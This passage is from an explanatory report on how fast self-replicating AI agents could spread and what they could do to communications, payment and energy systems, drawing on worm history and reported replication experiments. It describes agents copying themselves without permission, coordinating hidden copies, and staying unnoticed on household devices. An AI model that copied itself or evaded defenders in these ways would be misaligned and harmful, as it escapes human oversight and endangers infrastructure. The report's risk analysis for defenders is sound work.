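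Smaller models transfer faster but are less competent. Saxton ran the 1-billion-weight model in the table on a small home computer with 4 GB of memory and gave it a list of three devices it was allowed to control. When asked to switch on a garage light that was not on the list, the model produced the command anyway. A model that makes this kind of mistake would be unlikely to carry out a break-in with many steps.

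Slammer, a worm that attacked machines running Microsoft's database software in January 2003, shows how fast a very small program can spread. *Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) found that the number of infected machines initially doubled every 8.5 seconds. The worm infected more than 90% of the vulnerable machines within ten minutes, and at least 75,000 in all.

Slammer was 376 bytes long, so it fitted into a single packet, the unit in which networks send data. The 54-gigabyte model is more than 140 million times as large. Despite Slammer's small size, its growth slowed after about three minutes because parts of the internet could not carry all the traffic that infected machines were sending to find new victims.

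An AI agent that carried its own model could not come close to this speed, because it would have to copy the model's weights to each new machine. A worm whose copies shared one model would only have to copy its harness, which is much smaller, but it would still have to wait while the model worked out each attack. Somebody who wanted to infect as many machines as possible in ten minutes would do better to use AI to write a conventional worm.

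### Days on household devices

Zhou and Freeman forecast a doubling time of days for an agent spreading across household devices, but no agent has spread across real devices of this kind. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*, reports the rate as doubling every few days.

Slow computing alone could account for a delay of this length. Anthropic's 15 TV boxes ran at 0.39 tokens a second. At that speed, an attack that needed 100,000 tokens of reasoning and commands would take three days. It also took all 15 boxes to run one copy of the model, so an agent spreading this way would have to capture another 15 for each new working copy.

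The model on Saxton's computer wrote about 13 tokens a second, so it would finish the same 100,000 tokens in about two hours. A small model that was also competent could therefore spread much faster than the TV boxes suggest.

The table shows how long one copy would take to become many if targets never ran out and nobody removed any copies. The last row uses three days as an example of "days".

| Case | Doubling time | Time to about 1,000 copies | Time to about 1 million copies |
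|---|---|---|---|
| Slammer's early growth | 8.5 seconds | 1.5 minutes | 3 minutes |
| Palisade's pace, every attempt succeeds | 54 minutes | 9 hours | 18 hours |
| Palisade's pace, one attempt in three succeeds | 2 hours 9 minutes | 22 hours | 43 hours |
| Household devices | 3 days | 30 days | 60 days |

The Toronto worm, which had to find its own targets, was also slow. Guan and colleagues measured an average of about five generations in seven days, or one every 33 hours if they were evenly spaced. In that time the worm spread from one machine to about 21, doubling every 38 hours on average. It probably spread faster at first, since a network of 33 machines soon runs short of new targets.

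Nolan reports that Gregory Kurtzer, chief executive of the software company CIQ, rejected Anthropic's warning, partly because the researchers' own testing software launched the AI programs. That objection and the lack of passwords on the test devices are good reasons to doubt that such a replicator is only months away. Neither is a reason to think the estimated speed is too low, because devices with passwords would take longer to capture.

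One of Anthropic's results suggests that agents could spread faster as they learn, unlike a conventional worm, whose code does not improve from one victim to the next. When small models left notes for later copies, success at the setup task rose from 45% in the first generation to as much as 84% in later ones. If each round took the same time and setup were the only obstacle, this improvement would shorten the doubling time by about 40%.

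### Finding suitable machines

The simulator's unlimited supply of targets is its least realistic assumption. With 10,000 suitable machines in the world, the epidemic model gives about 5,200 copies after 12 hours at Palisade's pace, instead of the simulator's 11,000. With 1,000 machines it gives about 900, and the outbreak is nearly over because few targets remain.

Nobody knows how many machines an agent could spread to. The two types of GPU in the Toronto experiment belong to classes that have shipped in the millions over the past four years, according to Guan and colleagues, and companies, universities and cloud providers use them. But an agent could use only the GPUs attached to machines it could reach and break into. Many of the GPUs shipped are also in the same data centers, so there are fewer separate targets than GPUs.

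Scarce targets slow an outbreak from the start because the agent has to search for them. Palisade's agents did not have to search. If finding a suitable machine took six hours, each round would last nearly seven hours, and one copy would become about three in half a day, even if every attack succeeded.

Household devices are far more numerous, but few have memory to spare. Saxton also had a 4-billion-weight model ready to test, but it needed about 3.6 GB of memory, and the computer had only 3 GB free while running the lights as normal. An agent that took the memory anyway would probably stop the device from working properly, and the owner would notice.

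### Competition between copies

If copies of an agent search for targets without coordinating, they waste more and more effort on machines that another copy has already taken over, and several may end up running on the same machine. In 1988, the Morris worm disabled computers by overloading them with copies of itself.

The Toronto worm mostly avoided the problem because its copies shared the passwords they found and kept each other updated on which machines were already taken, so they did not attack the same one twice. A copy could therefore start with information that others had spent days collecting. To share it, the copies must be able to reach one another, and this produces network traffic that defenders can look for.

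Copies also compete for computing power. When the Toronto worm captured a weak device, it gained another place to attack from but no extra capacity to run its model. If weak devices greatly outnumber captured GPUs, their requests have to wait and each attack takes longer. Such a worm's growth therefore depends on how many GPUs it holds, and a count of infected machines could overstate its power.

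Agents with different instructions might fight over machines, as three Claude agents did in Anthropic's August experiment. This could slow their spread, but the machines' owners would be no better off.

### Visible traffic and defenders

Experts interviewed for Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* said that copying a large model would probably generate a lot of suspicious traffic, because it means moving hundreds of gigabytes around a monitored company network. One of them, Jeff Watkins of the consultancy NorthStar Intelligence, thinks a model as powerful as Mythos currently needs too much computing power to replicate itself.

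Air and colleagues agree that detection is possible in principle. Besides the transfers, an agent scans the network, starts new software for running models and raises GPU use. But they point out that everything except the scanning is routine in organizations that develop or run AI models, which are also the most likely to own suitable GPUs. Their replicas also copied the files and set up the software in different ways, so defenders could not rely on finding one fixed pattern.

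To bring R below 1 in the epidemic model, defenders must remove the average copy before it makes one successful copy of itself. For an agent that doubles every 54 minutes, this means removing copies after about 77 minutes on average. If only one attempt in three succeeds, defenders have about three hours. For an agent that doubles every three days, they have a little over four days.

If copies survived for 10 days, which is the median time companies take to detect an intrusion, R would be nearly 190 for the 54-minute agent and 2.3 for the three-day one. Companies would have to respond more than a hundred times as fast to stop the first agent and about twice as fast to stop the second. These values of R may be too high, since a worm would probably be easier to detect than most intruders.

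Detection also has to lead to action. OpenAI's staff found the agents' message board in June, but no action followed. Cleaning a machine without closing the way in does not help for long, because surviving copies could capture it again, as Guan and colleagues note of their worm.

### Why slow spread may go unnoticed

A slow agent gives defenders more time only if somebody is looking for it. Companies have security staff, but few people monitor a television box or a smart oven. Although its temperature rose from 54 to 68 degrees during the test, Saxton's computer kept doing its normal job throughout, so an owner would have had little reason to suspect anything.

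An outbreak that grows exponentially also stays small for most of its duration. An agent that doubled every three days would have about 1,000 copies after a month, scattered among the world's household devices. It would have about 33,000 after 45 days and about a million after 60, with three-quarters of the growth coming in the last six days.

Fast worms tend to be easy to notice. Slammer clogged networks within minutes, and WannaCry displayed a ransom demand on every computer it encrypted. An agent that only used spare computing power would produce no such obvious signs, so it could spread to more devices than their owners could realistically clean before anyone noticed it.

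### Distance and borders

Distance adds almost no delay. Signals in optical fiber travel at about 200,000 kilometers per second, so a message can go halfway around the world and back in about a fifth of a second. An attack that needed 1,000 such exchanges in sequence would be delayed by a little over three minutes. The speed of the slowest connection on the route matters much more, as the difference between 7 minutes and 6 hours for the same model shows.

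National borders usually make no technical difference, as Palisade's chain showed, because a machine's internet address works the same way from any country. Organizations around the world also run much of the same software, so a method that works in one country often works in another.

Some governments filter internet traffic at their borders, which could block some of an agent's routes. Filtering would do less against an agent already inside a multinational company, whose private network may connect offices in dozens of countries. NotPetya spread from Ukraine to the rest of Maersk through such links.

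## What could it do to communications and financial systems?

An agent that got into the right companies could probably interrupt phone, internet or payment services for hours or days, in several countries at once. If it destroyed or falsified a bank's records, recovery could take much longer. No self-replicating AI agent has attacked either sector, so the evidence comes from attacks people carried out with ordinary malware and from accidents that disabled the same systems.

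### Why the two sectors fail together

Phone companies and banks work mostly on the same kinds of Windows and Linux computers as other large businesses. An agent that can break into those computers could disrupt a phone company or bank with little of the knowledge of special machinery it would need to damage a power station. Conventional worms have already disrupted both sectors. Slammer left most of Bank of America's 13,000 cash machines unable to serve customers, and NotPetya infected Ukrainian banks and mobile operators.

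Communications failures can also stop payments. On July 8, 2022, the Canadian company Rogers made a mistake while updating its core network routers, and more than 12 million customers lost service for about a day. Interac, which runs Canada's debit card system, depended on Rogers, so shops across the country could not take debit cards, even from customers of other phone companies. Rogers' engineers relied on the same network to reach the faulty equipment and to talk to each other, which slowed the repair.

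The communications and financial sectors both buy essential services from a small number of suppliers. On October 20, 2026, a Google Cloud failure in London interrupted card payments, transfers and cash withdrawals at Revolut, an app-based bank, and services at several other financial institutions. A week later, the chair of the Single Resolution Board, the EU agency for failing banks, cited the case in the Financial Stability Board speech *Strengthening the crisis-preparedness community in an interconnected world*.

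A large cloud company usually has better security than most of its customers could manage themselves, so moving to one makes a break-in at any one customer less likely. But a break-in at the cloud company could affect all of its customers on the same day.

### The layers of a communications network

| Layer | What it does | What happens if it fails | Main fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cables and satellites | Carry the signals | A region's connections slow down or stop | Other cables, and satellite links for urgent traffic |
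| Routing | Tells each network where to send data next | Whole networks disappear from the internet, though their machines still work | A separate network through which engineers can correct the routes |
| Domain name system (DNS) | Turns a web address into the numerical address of a machine | Websites keep running but users can't find them | A second DNS provider |
| Mobile operators | Check each subscriber and connect calls and data | Phones lose service, and so do card terminals and alarms that use the mobile network | Rival operators, Wi-Fi and landlines |
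| Cloud hosts | Run other companies' websites and software | Many unrelated services stop together | Copies in another region or with another host |

Software has less power over undersea cables than over any other part of the communications network. An agent could not cut a cable, though it might disable the computers that manage one. Undersea cables carry nearly all data between continents, and they already break 150 to 200 times a year, mostly because of fishing gear and anchors. Users seldom notice because the traffic moves to other cables, except in places that have only one. A volcanic eruption broke Tonga's only cable in January 2022, and the repair took five weeks.

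Computers control all the other layers, so an agent could in principle disrupt any of them. It could sometimes disrupt a company without breaking into it.

### Mirai and the attack on Dyn

Mirai was a conventional worm that infected home cameras, video recorders and routers by trying about 60 factory-set passwords. It captured nearly 65,000 devices in its first 20 hours and about 600,000 at its peak, according to a 2017 study by Antonakakis and colleagues. Mirai's operators used the devices as a botnet, a group of hijacked machines that can flood one target with traffic until it can no longer respond to real users.

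On October 21, 2016, attackers used a Mirai botnet to attack Dyn, a DNS company in New Hampshire. Dyn estimated that up to 100,000 devices took part. Twitter, Netflix, Reddit and PayPal became hard to reach for several hours, mainly in North America and Europe, although their own servers were working. US prosecutors later said that the attackers had been trying to knock Sony's PlayStation Network offline. The other companies were affected because they also used Dyn.

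Dyn restored its service the same day by filtering the traffic, and the attack destroyed no data. Customers with a second DNS provider had much less trouble, but few companies adopted this inexpensive precaution. Kashaf, Sekar and Agarwal of Carnegie Mellon University found in 2020 that websites' reliance on a single outside DNS provider had grown slightly since 2016. Of the 100,000 most popular sites, 89% would suffer if an outside supplier of their DNS, content delivery or security certificates failed.

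Attackers could repeat the Dyn attack without AI, but an AI agent could also infect devices whose owners had changed the factory password, by looking for another way in. The larger botnet would still not necessarily overwhelm the biggest network companies. A million household devices, each sending 20 megabits per second, would produce 20 terabits per second. In 2025 Cloudflare, a company that protects websites from floods of traffic, blocked an attack of 29.7 terabits per second from a conventional botnet called Aisuru. Smaller providers, and the local networks the infected devices are on, would be in more danger.

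### Attacks from inside the operator

Attackers who get inside a network operator's own systems can do damage that traffic filtering can't fix. On February 24, 2022, about an hour before Russian troops invaded Ukraine, attackers entered the management system of KA-SAT, a satellite internet network owned by the American company Viasat. They sent commands that overwrote part of the memory in tens of thousands of customers' modems. The satellite was unharmed, but the modems could no longer connect to it. Viasat shipped nearly 30,000 replacement modems.

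The target was presumably Ukraine, and the United States, Britain and the European Union blamed Russia. But KA-SAT served customers across Europe, and most of the disabled modems were outside Ukraine. In Germany, the manufacturer Enercon lost remote contact with 5,800 wind turbines and did not reconnect most of them until well into April. The turbines kept generating power because they could run automatically. Victor Zhora, a senior Ukrainian cybersecurity official, first spoke of a huge loss of communications but later said that the military had used satellite links mainly as a backup to landlines.

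An attack on Kyivstar, Ukraine's largest mobile operator, affected far more people. On December 12, 2023, hackers wiped thousands of its virtual servers and office computers, and about 24 million subscribers lost service. Air-raid sirens failed in some towns, and banks reported trouble with card terminals and cash machines that used Kyivstar's network. Subscribers could not use rival networks through national roaming, a wartime arrangement, because the rival operator had to check each phone with Kyivstar's disabled systems. Many people bought a rival's SIM card instead. Kyivstar restored all its services by December 20.

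Illia Vitiuk, then head of cybersecurity at Ukraine's security service, told Reuters that the attackers had been inside Kyivstar since at least May and had probably had full access since November. An AI agent might work faster. OpenAI's agents gained administrator-level access to several of Hugging Face's clusters in under 13 hours. However, Hugging Face does not run a mobile network, and no published test has included the specialist equipment at the core of one. An agent might not need to understand that equipment, because much of the damage at Kyivstar came from wiping ordinary servers.

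An agent whose goal is to keep spreading would have a reason not to damage the network, because every design needs a connection to reach new victims. The Toronto worm's copies on weak machines also needed one to reach their model. Serious damage to communications is therefore more likely to come from an agent that someone releases to destroy things than from one that only seeks computing power. The main exception is accidental congestion, which Slammer caused.

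### The CrowdStrike fault

The widest disruption of this kind was an accident caused by CrowdStrike, which sells security software that runs with deep access to its customers' computers. At 04:09 UTC on July 19, 2024, it sent out a faulty update that made Windows machines crash and crash again when they restarted. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million machines had crashed by then. That is about 40 times as many as WannaCry is known to have infected.

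Those 8.5 million machines were less than 1% of the world's Windows computers. But large organizations buy CrowdStrike's software for their most critical computers, so systems at airlines, hospitals, broadcasters and banks failed on the same morning. Delta Air Lines canceled about 7,000 flights over five days. The insurance analysts Parametrix estimated that the largest American companies, excluding Microsoft, had direct losses of $5.4 billion.

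The repair was simple, but somebody usually had to do it at each machine, because a computer that keeps crashing can't download a fix. About 97% of the affected machines were running again within a week. Few failures on that scale would be easier to recover from, because the company knew the cause within hours, the data was intact, and no attacker was trying to disable the repaired machines again.

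An agent could hit millions of computers in 78 minutes if it took over a supplier's update system, which is how NotPetya reached its first victims. Spreading from one machine to the next would normally take longer. Suppliers can limit this danger by sending each update to a small group of machines first and checking for problems, as CrowdStrike began doing after its faulty update. Using a mix of operating systems and security software also helps, since that update did not affect Macs, Linux machines or Windows computers with a competitor's software.

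### Following a payment

Security specialists distinguish three kinds of harm to a computer system: loss of availability, when people can't use the system; loss of integrity, when its data is wrong; and loss of confidentiality, when outsiders can read its data. Each can affect a payment, and the effects differ at each stage of the payment.

Suppose a British company pays a supplier £50,000. The company instructs its bank, which checks the request, takes the money off the company's balance and sends a payment message over a network that other banks share. The Bank of England settles the payment by moving £50,000 from the account it holds for the company's bank to the account it holds for the supplier's bank. The supplier's bank then adds the money to the supplier's balance. For small payments, banks usually add up what they owe each other and settle only the difference.

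| Stage | Loss of availability | Loss of integrity | Loss of confidentiality |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company instructs its bank | The company can't pay online | An intruder changes the recipient | Stolen passwords make later fraud possible |
| The bank updates its records | The bank can't tell who has enough money | Balances are wrong, perhaps in the backups too | Thieves obtain customers' details |
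| The bank sends a message | Payments pile up in a queue | False orders look genuine | Outsiders learn who is paying whom |
| The central bank settles | Large payments wait at every bank | Banks disagree about who owns the money | Traders learn which banks are short of cash |

A short outage is disruptive but manageable, even at the center of the financial system. On October 20, 2014, the Bank of England's settlement system was down for about nine hours, delaying house purchases across the country. Staff made the most urgent payments by hand and kept the system open until 8 p.m., and all of that day's payments went through.

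False payment orders are harder to deal with because a settled payment is usually final. In 2016, North Korean hackers sent 35 false orders, worth about $951 million, to transfer money out of the Bangladesh central bank's account at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. The New York Fed blocked 30 of them, but the $81 million the thieves kept had already reached accounts in the Philippines by the time anyone tried to stop it.

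Wrong balances could do the most harm. If an intruder has been altering a bank's records for weeks, nobody knows which backup to trust, whereas in an outage everyone still agrees on what the bank owed the night before. The speech by the Single Resolution Board's chair describes a bank that is losing deposits quickly while its data is unreliable. The authorities would have to decide whether the bank was failing without knowing how much money it had. Its position could get worse while they waited for better data, but acting at once might mean closing a sound bank.

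No publicly known attack has corrupted a major bank's records on a large scale. Such an attack would be hard to hide, because banks compare their records with those of other banks and the central bank every day. American banks can also join Sheltered Harbor, an industry scheme whose members back up customers' account data every night to a vault separate from their networks. These backups protect against an agent that wipes or encrypts records, but much less against one that alters them slowly.

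### Disruption at ICBC and ION

On November 8, 2023, ransomware from the criminal group LockBit hit the New York brokerage of the Industrial and Commercial Bank of China (ICBC), the world's largest bank by assets. The brokerage settled trades in US government bonds for other investment firms. It disconnected its infected systems and could no longer send settlement details electronically to BNY Mellon, the bank at the center of that market, so staff sent them across Manhattan by messenger on a USB stick.

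The brokerage temporarily owed BNY Mellon $9 billion, many times its own capital, and its parent company had to put in money. Its customers sent their trades through other brokers. The bond market kept working, though some traders suspected the attack had contributed to weak demand at an auction of 30-year bonds on November 9.

Hackers can also disrupt financial markets by attacking a software supplier instead of a bank. Earlier that year, on January 31, LockBit had attacked a unit of ION, whose software helps brokers process trades in futures and options. The attack affected only 42 clients, but some had to process trades by hand for days. The US regulator that publishes weekly figures on these markets fell several weeks behind because brokers could not send it accurate data.

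In both cases the manual procedures worked because most of the market was unharmed. ICBC's customers could use other brokers, and BNY Mellon had staff free to deal with one client's USB stick. An agent that disabled dozens of brokers in the same week would remove much of that spare capacity. Reconnecting would also be slow, because a bank that has cut off an infected partner will first want proof that the partner's systems are clean.

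Exchanges can halt trading to give people time to find out whether a piece of news or a price is real, but nobody can sell during a halt. The main American stock markets stop for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls by 7%, and for the rest of the day if it falls by 20%. In August 2020, a flood of traffic disabled the website where New Zealand's stock exchange posts company announcements. The exchange's trading system still worked, but it halted trading on four days in a row because investors could not all see the same information.

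### The Lloyd's payments scenario

In October 2023, Lloyd's of London, the insurance market, and the Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies published an estimate of what a much larger attack could cost. They assumed a cyberattack on a major payments system would disrupt businesses around the world. They compared economic output in 107 countries over the following five years with what it would have been without the attack.

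The loss ranges from $2.2 trillion in the mildest of three versions to $16 trillion in the most extreme. Most news reports gave the average of the three weighted by likelihood, $3.5 trillion. This is close to the bottom of the range because the extreme version has a much lower probability in the model. The average loss is a little over half a percent of world output over the five years, and the extreme loss is about 3%.

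These figures can help an insurer judge whether it could survive such an event. They are weak evidence of what an AI agent would do, because the scenario assumes that the attack succeeds and that other payment systems can't take over quickly. The average is about 350 times the estimated cost of NotPetya, and no payment disruption so far has come near that scale. The figures also depend heavily on how long the disruption lasts, and the Bank of England's experience in 2014 suggests that a single day would do little lasting harm.

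### What the authorities said in 2026

Financial authorities became much more worried in 2026. In May the Bank of England, Britain's Financial Conduct Authority and the Treasury jointly warned the firms they regulate. According to Digital Watch's *UK financial regulators highlight operational risks linked to frontier AI*, they judged that current models may already outperform skilled human hackers in some respects, while working faster and on a larger scale.

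The Bank of England's July *Financial Stability Report* (2026) set out three ways this could develop. In the best case, defenders use AI to fix flaws faster than attackers can exploit them, and the main burden is constant patching. In the intermediate case, the large banks protect themselves, but attacks on smaller shared suppliers, or on telecoms and energy companies, disrupt many financial firms at once. In the worst case, attackers quickly obtain much stronger models, unfixed flaws pile up across the industry, and disruption spreads through payments, trading and settlement.

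The intermediate case is closest to what has already happened. ION was a small shared supplier, Rogers was a telecoms company, and both times the damage reached financial firms whose own defenses had not failed. The best case looks less likely than it did in July, because it requires hacking ability to improve and spread slowly. The Bank of England's November *Financial Stability Report* (2026) described further growth in the abilities of AI agents and open-weight models, and said that recent incidents had shown how hard agents are to control.

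The Bank said little about self-replication. In July it cited a METR finding that AI companies' internal agents plausibly had the means to install or copy themselves without permission, but could not do so robustly. It also noted that models had completed hacking tests only on small, undefended networks. GPT-6.2 Astra's success on Zero Energy has since weakened the second point, though that network had no active defenders either.

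Patching software also carries a risk, whether or not anybody releases an agent. Members of the Financial Stability Board (2026) agreed in June that patching matters but can add to the problem if firms rush it or do it badly. The Bank reported that Mozilla had fixed 423 bugs in its Firefox browser in one month, about 20 times its usual number. A bank that has to install that many changes has less time to test each one, and an untested change can cause an outage, as CrowdStrike's did.

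In August, Andrew Bailey, who heads both the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board (FSB), wrote to the G20's finance ministers and central bank governors. The FSB (2026) described cyber risk as the most immediate concern about advanced AI. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Financial Stability Board Sounds the Alarm Over Frontier AI Risks*, Bailey warned in the letter that AI could change the "speed, scale and economics" of cyber risk and undermine confidence across the financial system, particularly because so many firms use the same few suppliers. *AI models pose cyber risks that can threaten financial stability* (Roland, 2026) quotes his prediction that the risks "will not respect national borders".

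Bailey asked firms to prepare for several of them to fail at once, or for a supplier they share to fail. According to the ABA Banking Journal (2026), this includes restoring critical systems from "bare metal", or rebuilding them on empty machines without relying on anything an intruder may have touched. The Bank of England is considering whether to expect this of the most important systems, or to require a backup that could provide a minimal service while the main system is down. Either measure would help against a replicating agent, which might otherwise return from a machine that nobody had cleaned. Both are expensive, and neither is yet a general requirement.

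### Weaknesses in the encryption that both sectors use

Phone companies and banks rely on cryptography, which protects bank logins, calls, chats and Wi-Fi networks (Paoletto, 2026, *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*). Its mathematical methods include encryption, which hides a message from anyone without the right key, and digital signatures, which prove that a message or software update comes from the sender and that nobody has altered it.

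AI began to find weaknesses in these methods in 2026. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) describes a serious attack on HAWK, a proposed signature method, and a new attack on a deliberately weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Neither attack affected any system in use. In late November, Anthropic published further results that lowered its long-term confidence in some methods based on mathematical structures called lattices, but it said the results had no practical consequences for today's security systems.

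On December 2, the US National Security Agency (NSA) and two other American agencies issued a more serious warning that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use". According to *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026), the agencies added that there was no immediate and widespread threat. The NSA still told the operators of the government's most sensitive networks to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography. These newer methods use different mathematics and are designed to resist quantum computers.

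On December 5, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI confirmed in a joint statement that each company, while testing unreleased models, had independently discovered flaws in certain cryptographic methods that internet security relies on. Because these flaws are mathematical, they have always existed, and no ordinary software patch can remove them. The companies said the findings were unrelated to the November papers and did not affect the official American post-quantum standards. They have not published their methods.

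The companies did not name the affected systems. Matthew Prince, Cloudflare's chief executive, had received a briefing and advised people to assume that the problem affects anything that uses RSA or elliptic curves, the two families of methods behind most secure websites. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes this advice and a report that British officials also saw no immediate threat. The NSA's guidance suggests larger RSA keys as a stopgap for systems that can't change yet. That would make sense if the weakness reduced the effort needed to break RSA but left it difficult. However, the guidance does not say that RSA is broken, and outsiders can only guess at what the weakness is.

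Security experts said there was no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption (Geller, 2026, *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*). But they spoke two days before the companies' statement, which makes the concern harder to dismiss. Still, a real mathematical weakness can be impractical to exploit.

If attackers could exploit a weakness in cryptography with few resources, a self-replicating agent would probably gain more from forging digital signatures than from reading encrypted messages. An agent that could forge a software company's signature could pass off a copy of itself as a genuine update. It would still have to deliver the update, but one of the main checks against fake updates would no longer work. In finance, a forged signature could make a false payment order look real. Reading encrypted traffic would be more useful to spies, and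 the NSA warns that adversaries already collect encrypted data in the hope of reading it later.

For now, this does not help an agent spread. The agents in the laboratory tests got in through software flaws and weak or stolen passwords, which are much easier to use. The two companies have restricted access to their findings and are adding safeguards to stop their models from helping with new attacks on common cryptography. But they acknowledge that American laboratories are not the only ones doing such research, so somebody else may find the same weaknesses.

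The defense is to replace the affected methods before that happens. NIST (2026), the agency that sets the American standards, remains confident in its post-quantum methods and wants organizations to start with their most critical systems. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their own systems by the middle of 2027. The American government has later deadlines. An order from June requires it to replace the key exchange methods in its most important systems by 2030 and the signature methods by 2031, and gives agencies until 2035 to finish.

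The change will be slow for banks and phone companies, because they first have to find where they use the old methods, including in equipment they bought years ago and in their suppliers' software. Some of that equipment will need replacing. They also have to coordinate, since a bank that drops an old method can't exchange messages with a partner that supports nothing newer. Many will run both old and new methods for a while, which keeps payments and calls going but leaves the weaker method available to an attacker.

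## What could it do to electricity and fuel supply?

An agent that got into the right companies could probably stop fuel deliveries for days or cut power to a region for hours. Wrecking power stations or large transformers would be much harder, because that takes knowledge of the particular plant as well as hacking skill. No self-replicating AI agent has attacked an energy company, but human hackers have done so with ordinary malware. In 2026 an AI model completed a simulated attack on an industrial control system for the first time.

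### How control systems differ from office computers

An industrial control system is the set of computers that run physical equipment such as power stations, substations and pipelines. Small, rugged computers called controllers read sensors and operate valves and switches. Operators in a control room watch the readings and send commands, often to sites with no staff.

| | Office computer | Industrial control system |
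|---|---|---|
| Main job | Handles information | Measures and moves physical equipment |
| Typical working life | 3 to 5 years | Often 15 years or more |
| Patching | Usually automatic | Often waits for a planned shutdown |
| Unexpected restart | A nuisance | May stop production |
| Fallback | Backups and spare computers | Staff who work the equipment by hand |

Energy companies usually separate the control network from the office network. The separation is rarely complete, because managers want production figures and suppliers want remote access for maintenance.

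Safety devices add protection that doesn't depend on the operators. A protection relay, for example, disconnects a power line or generator when the current or voltage leaves its safe range. In spring 2025, hackers tried to disrupt a thermal power plant in Sweden, but the plant's built-in protection stopped them, according to a Swedish minister cited in Kaspersky ICS CERT's *A brief overview of the main incidents in industrial cybersecurity* (2026).

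Staff can also often keep a plant running without its computers. In March 2026, ransomware infected the control system of a water treatment plant in Minot, North Dakota. Staff kept the plant operating by working manually for about 16 hours, until they had a replacement server.

Controllers are far too weak to run a language model, so an AI agent would have to direct them from a more powerful machine. It might not be able to reach such a machine from an isolated control network.

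### Stopping supply from the office

A worm can interrupt fuel supply without infecting this equipment. Colonial Pipeline carries about 45% of the fuel used on the American East Coast. On May 7, 2021, an employee found a ransom note from the DarkSide group on an office computer. The company shut down all 5,500 miles of pipeline within just over an hour because it feared the ransomware would spread to the control system. Investigators later found no evidence that it had.

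Colonial paid a $4.4 million ransom and restarted the pipeline on May 12, but deliveries took several more days to return to normal. Thousands of filling stations ran dry, partly because drivers rushed to fill their tanks. The hackers had got in through an old remote-access account that needed only a password.

A self-replicating agent would make the decision to restart harder, because any replica left behind could reinfect the company's computers.

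Some companies can keep producing while their office computers are down. In August 2012 a destructive program called Shamoon wiped about 30,000 computers at Saudi Aramco, the state oil company. The wells kept pumping, but the company reportedly had to turn away tanker trucks because it could not process payments.

### The Ukrainian outages of 2015 and 2016

On December 23, 2015, hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers of three regional power companies in Ukraine. They had been inside the companies' networks for months. They took over the operators' controls and opened circuit breakers at substations while staff watched the cursors move on their screens. They also wiped computers and disabled communications equipment, so operators could not reverse the commands remotely.

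Crews restored power within one to six hours by driving to the substations and closing the breakers by hand, but the companies' control centers were still not fully working two months later.

A second attack, on December 17, 2016, hit a single transmission substation near Kyiv and cut off about a fifth of the city's electricity for just over an hour. Staff again restored power manually. This time the hackers used a program, Industroyer, that could send commands to substation equipment without a person working the controls. Dragos, an industrial security company, later concluded that the hackers had also tried to disable protective devices, apparently to cause physical damage. The attempt failed because of errors in the code.

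The United States blames both attacks on the Russian military intelligence unit that it accuses of launching NotPetya. So even a well-funded state team with months of access caused only short outages. But Ukraine's crews were used to switching equipment by hand, and a more automated grid with fewer field staff might take longer to recover.

### Stuxnet

Stuxnet is the best-known worm to have destroyed machinery. It targeted the Natanz uranium enrichment plant in Iran, whose control network had no internet connection, and got in on USB sticks. It changed the speed of the centrifuges, the spinning machines that enrich uranium, while the operators' screens showed normal readings. It may have destroyed about 1,000 of the plant's roughly 9,000 centrifuges before researchers discovered it in 2010. Iran replaced them and continued enrichment.

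The worm also spread far beyond Natanz. By September 2010 the security company Symantec had counted about 100,000 infected computers, some 60% of them in Iran. The others suffered little harm, because Stuxnet attacked machinery only when it found the equipment its makers had specified. The United States and Israel are widely believed to have made it, but neither has admitted it.

Stuxnet showed that isolating a plant's computers from outside networks can fail to protect them, but an AI worm could not easily repeat that attack. Stuxnet was a small program that carried a finished plan, prepared by people who knew the plant in detail. An AI agent that reached an isolated plant on a USB stick would have to bring its model with it and find a computer there able to run it. Otherwise, it could only leave behind a conventional program, which could not adapt.

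Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026) describes fast16, a program whose main parts date from 2005. It spread through Windows networks and quietly falsified the results of engineering simulations, including some that matter only in nuclear weapons design. Very few groups could have written it, which suggests that the knowledge needed to wreck industrial plants is rare.

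### The attack on Poland

On December 29, 2025, during snowstorms and low temperatures, hackers attacked at least 30 Polish wind and solar farms and a plant that supplies heat to nearly half a million customers. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* by CERT Polska, Poland's national computer emergency team, says the attacks were meant purely to destroy and compares them to arson.

At the wind and solar farms, the hackers disabled controllers and other equipment in the substations that connect the farms to the grid. The grid companies lost contact with the farms and could no longer control them remotely, but the farms kept generating. Germany's wind turbines had also kept generating without remote control after the Viasat attack. CERT Polska judged that the hackers could have interrupted generation, but that losing all 30 farms at once would not have destabilized the Polish grid.

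The heating plant escaped damage because its security software detected the destructive program and stopped it on more than 100 machines. The hackers tried a slightly modified version the same day, and it also failed.

They got further at a smaller plant, which supplies heat to 50,000 people. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* found that they shut down a steam turbine and a water treatment system there. Staff restored the controllers from backups, and no customer lost heat or electricity. The company first blamed a contractor's mistake because maintenance was under way.

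The hackers had reached this plant from a wind farm, through a private mobile data network that a grid company used to communicate with its sites. The network let devices at unrelated sites connect to one another. CERT Polska found that this setup was common in Poland and believes it is widespread abroad. Many energy companies may therefore have connections between sites that they don't know about, which a self-replicating agent could use to spread.

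Most of the damage depended on factory-set passwords. The hackers also appear to have automated part of the attack, but when the automation failed on one device, it did not continue to the remaining devices in that part of the network. The same day, a program destroyed files at a manufacturing company, and the hackers probably used a language model to write part of it. That part seems to have been meant to save time, but it made the program slower.

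### What lasting damage would take

To turn access into lasting physical damage, an agent would need to reach the right controllers, understand what they do in that particular plant, and overcome the safety devices before staff intervened. The need to understand the plant has probably prevented the most attacks. Sending a command to a controller is easy, as Help Net Security points out, but working out which command would break something takes engineering knowledge.

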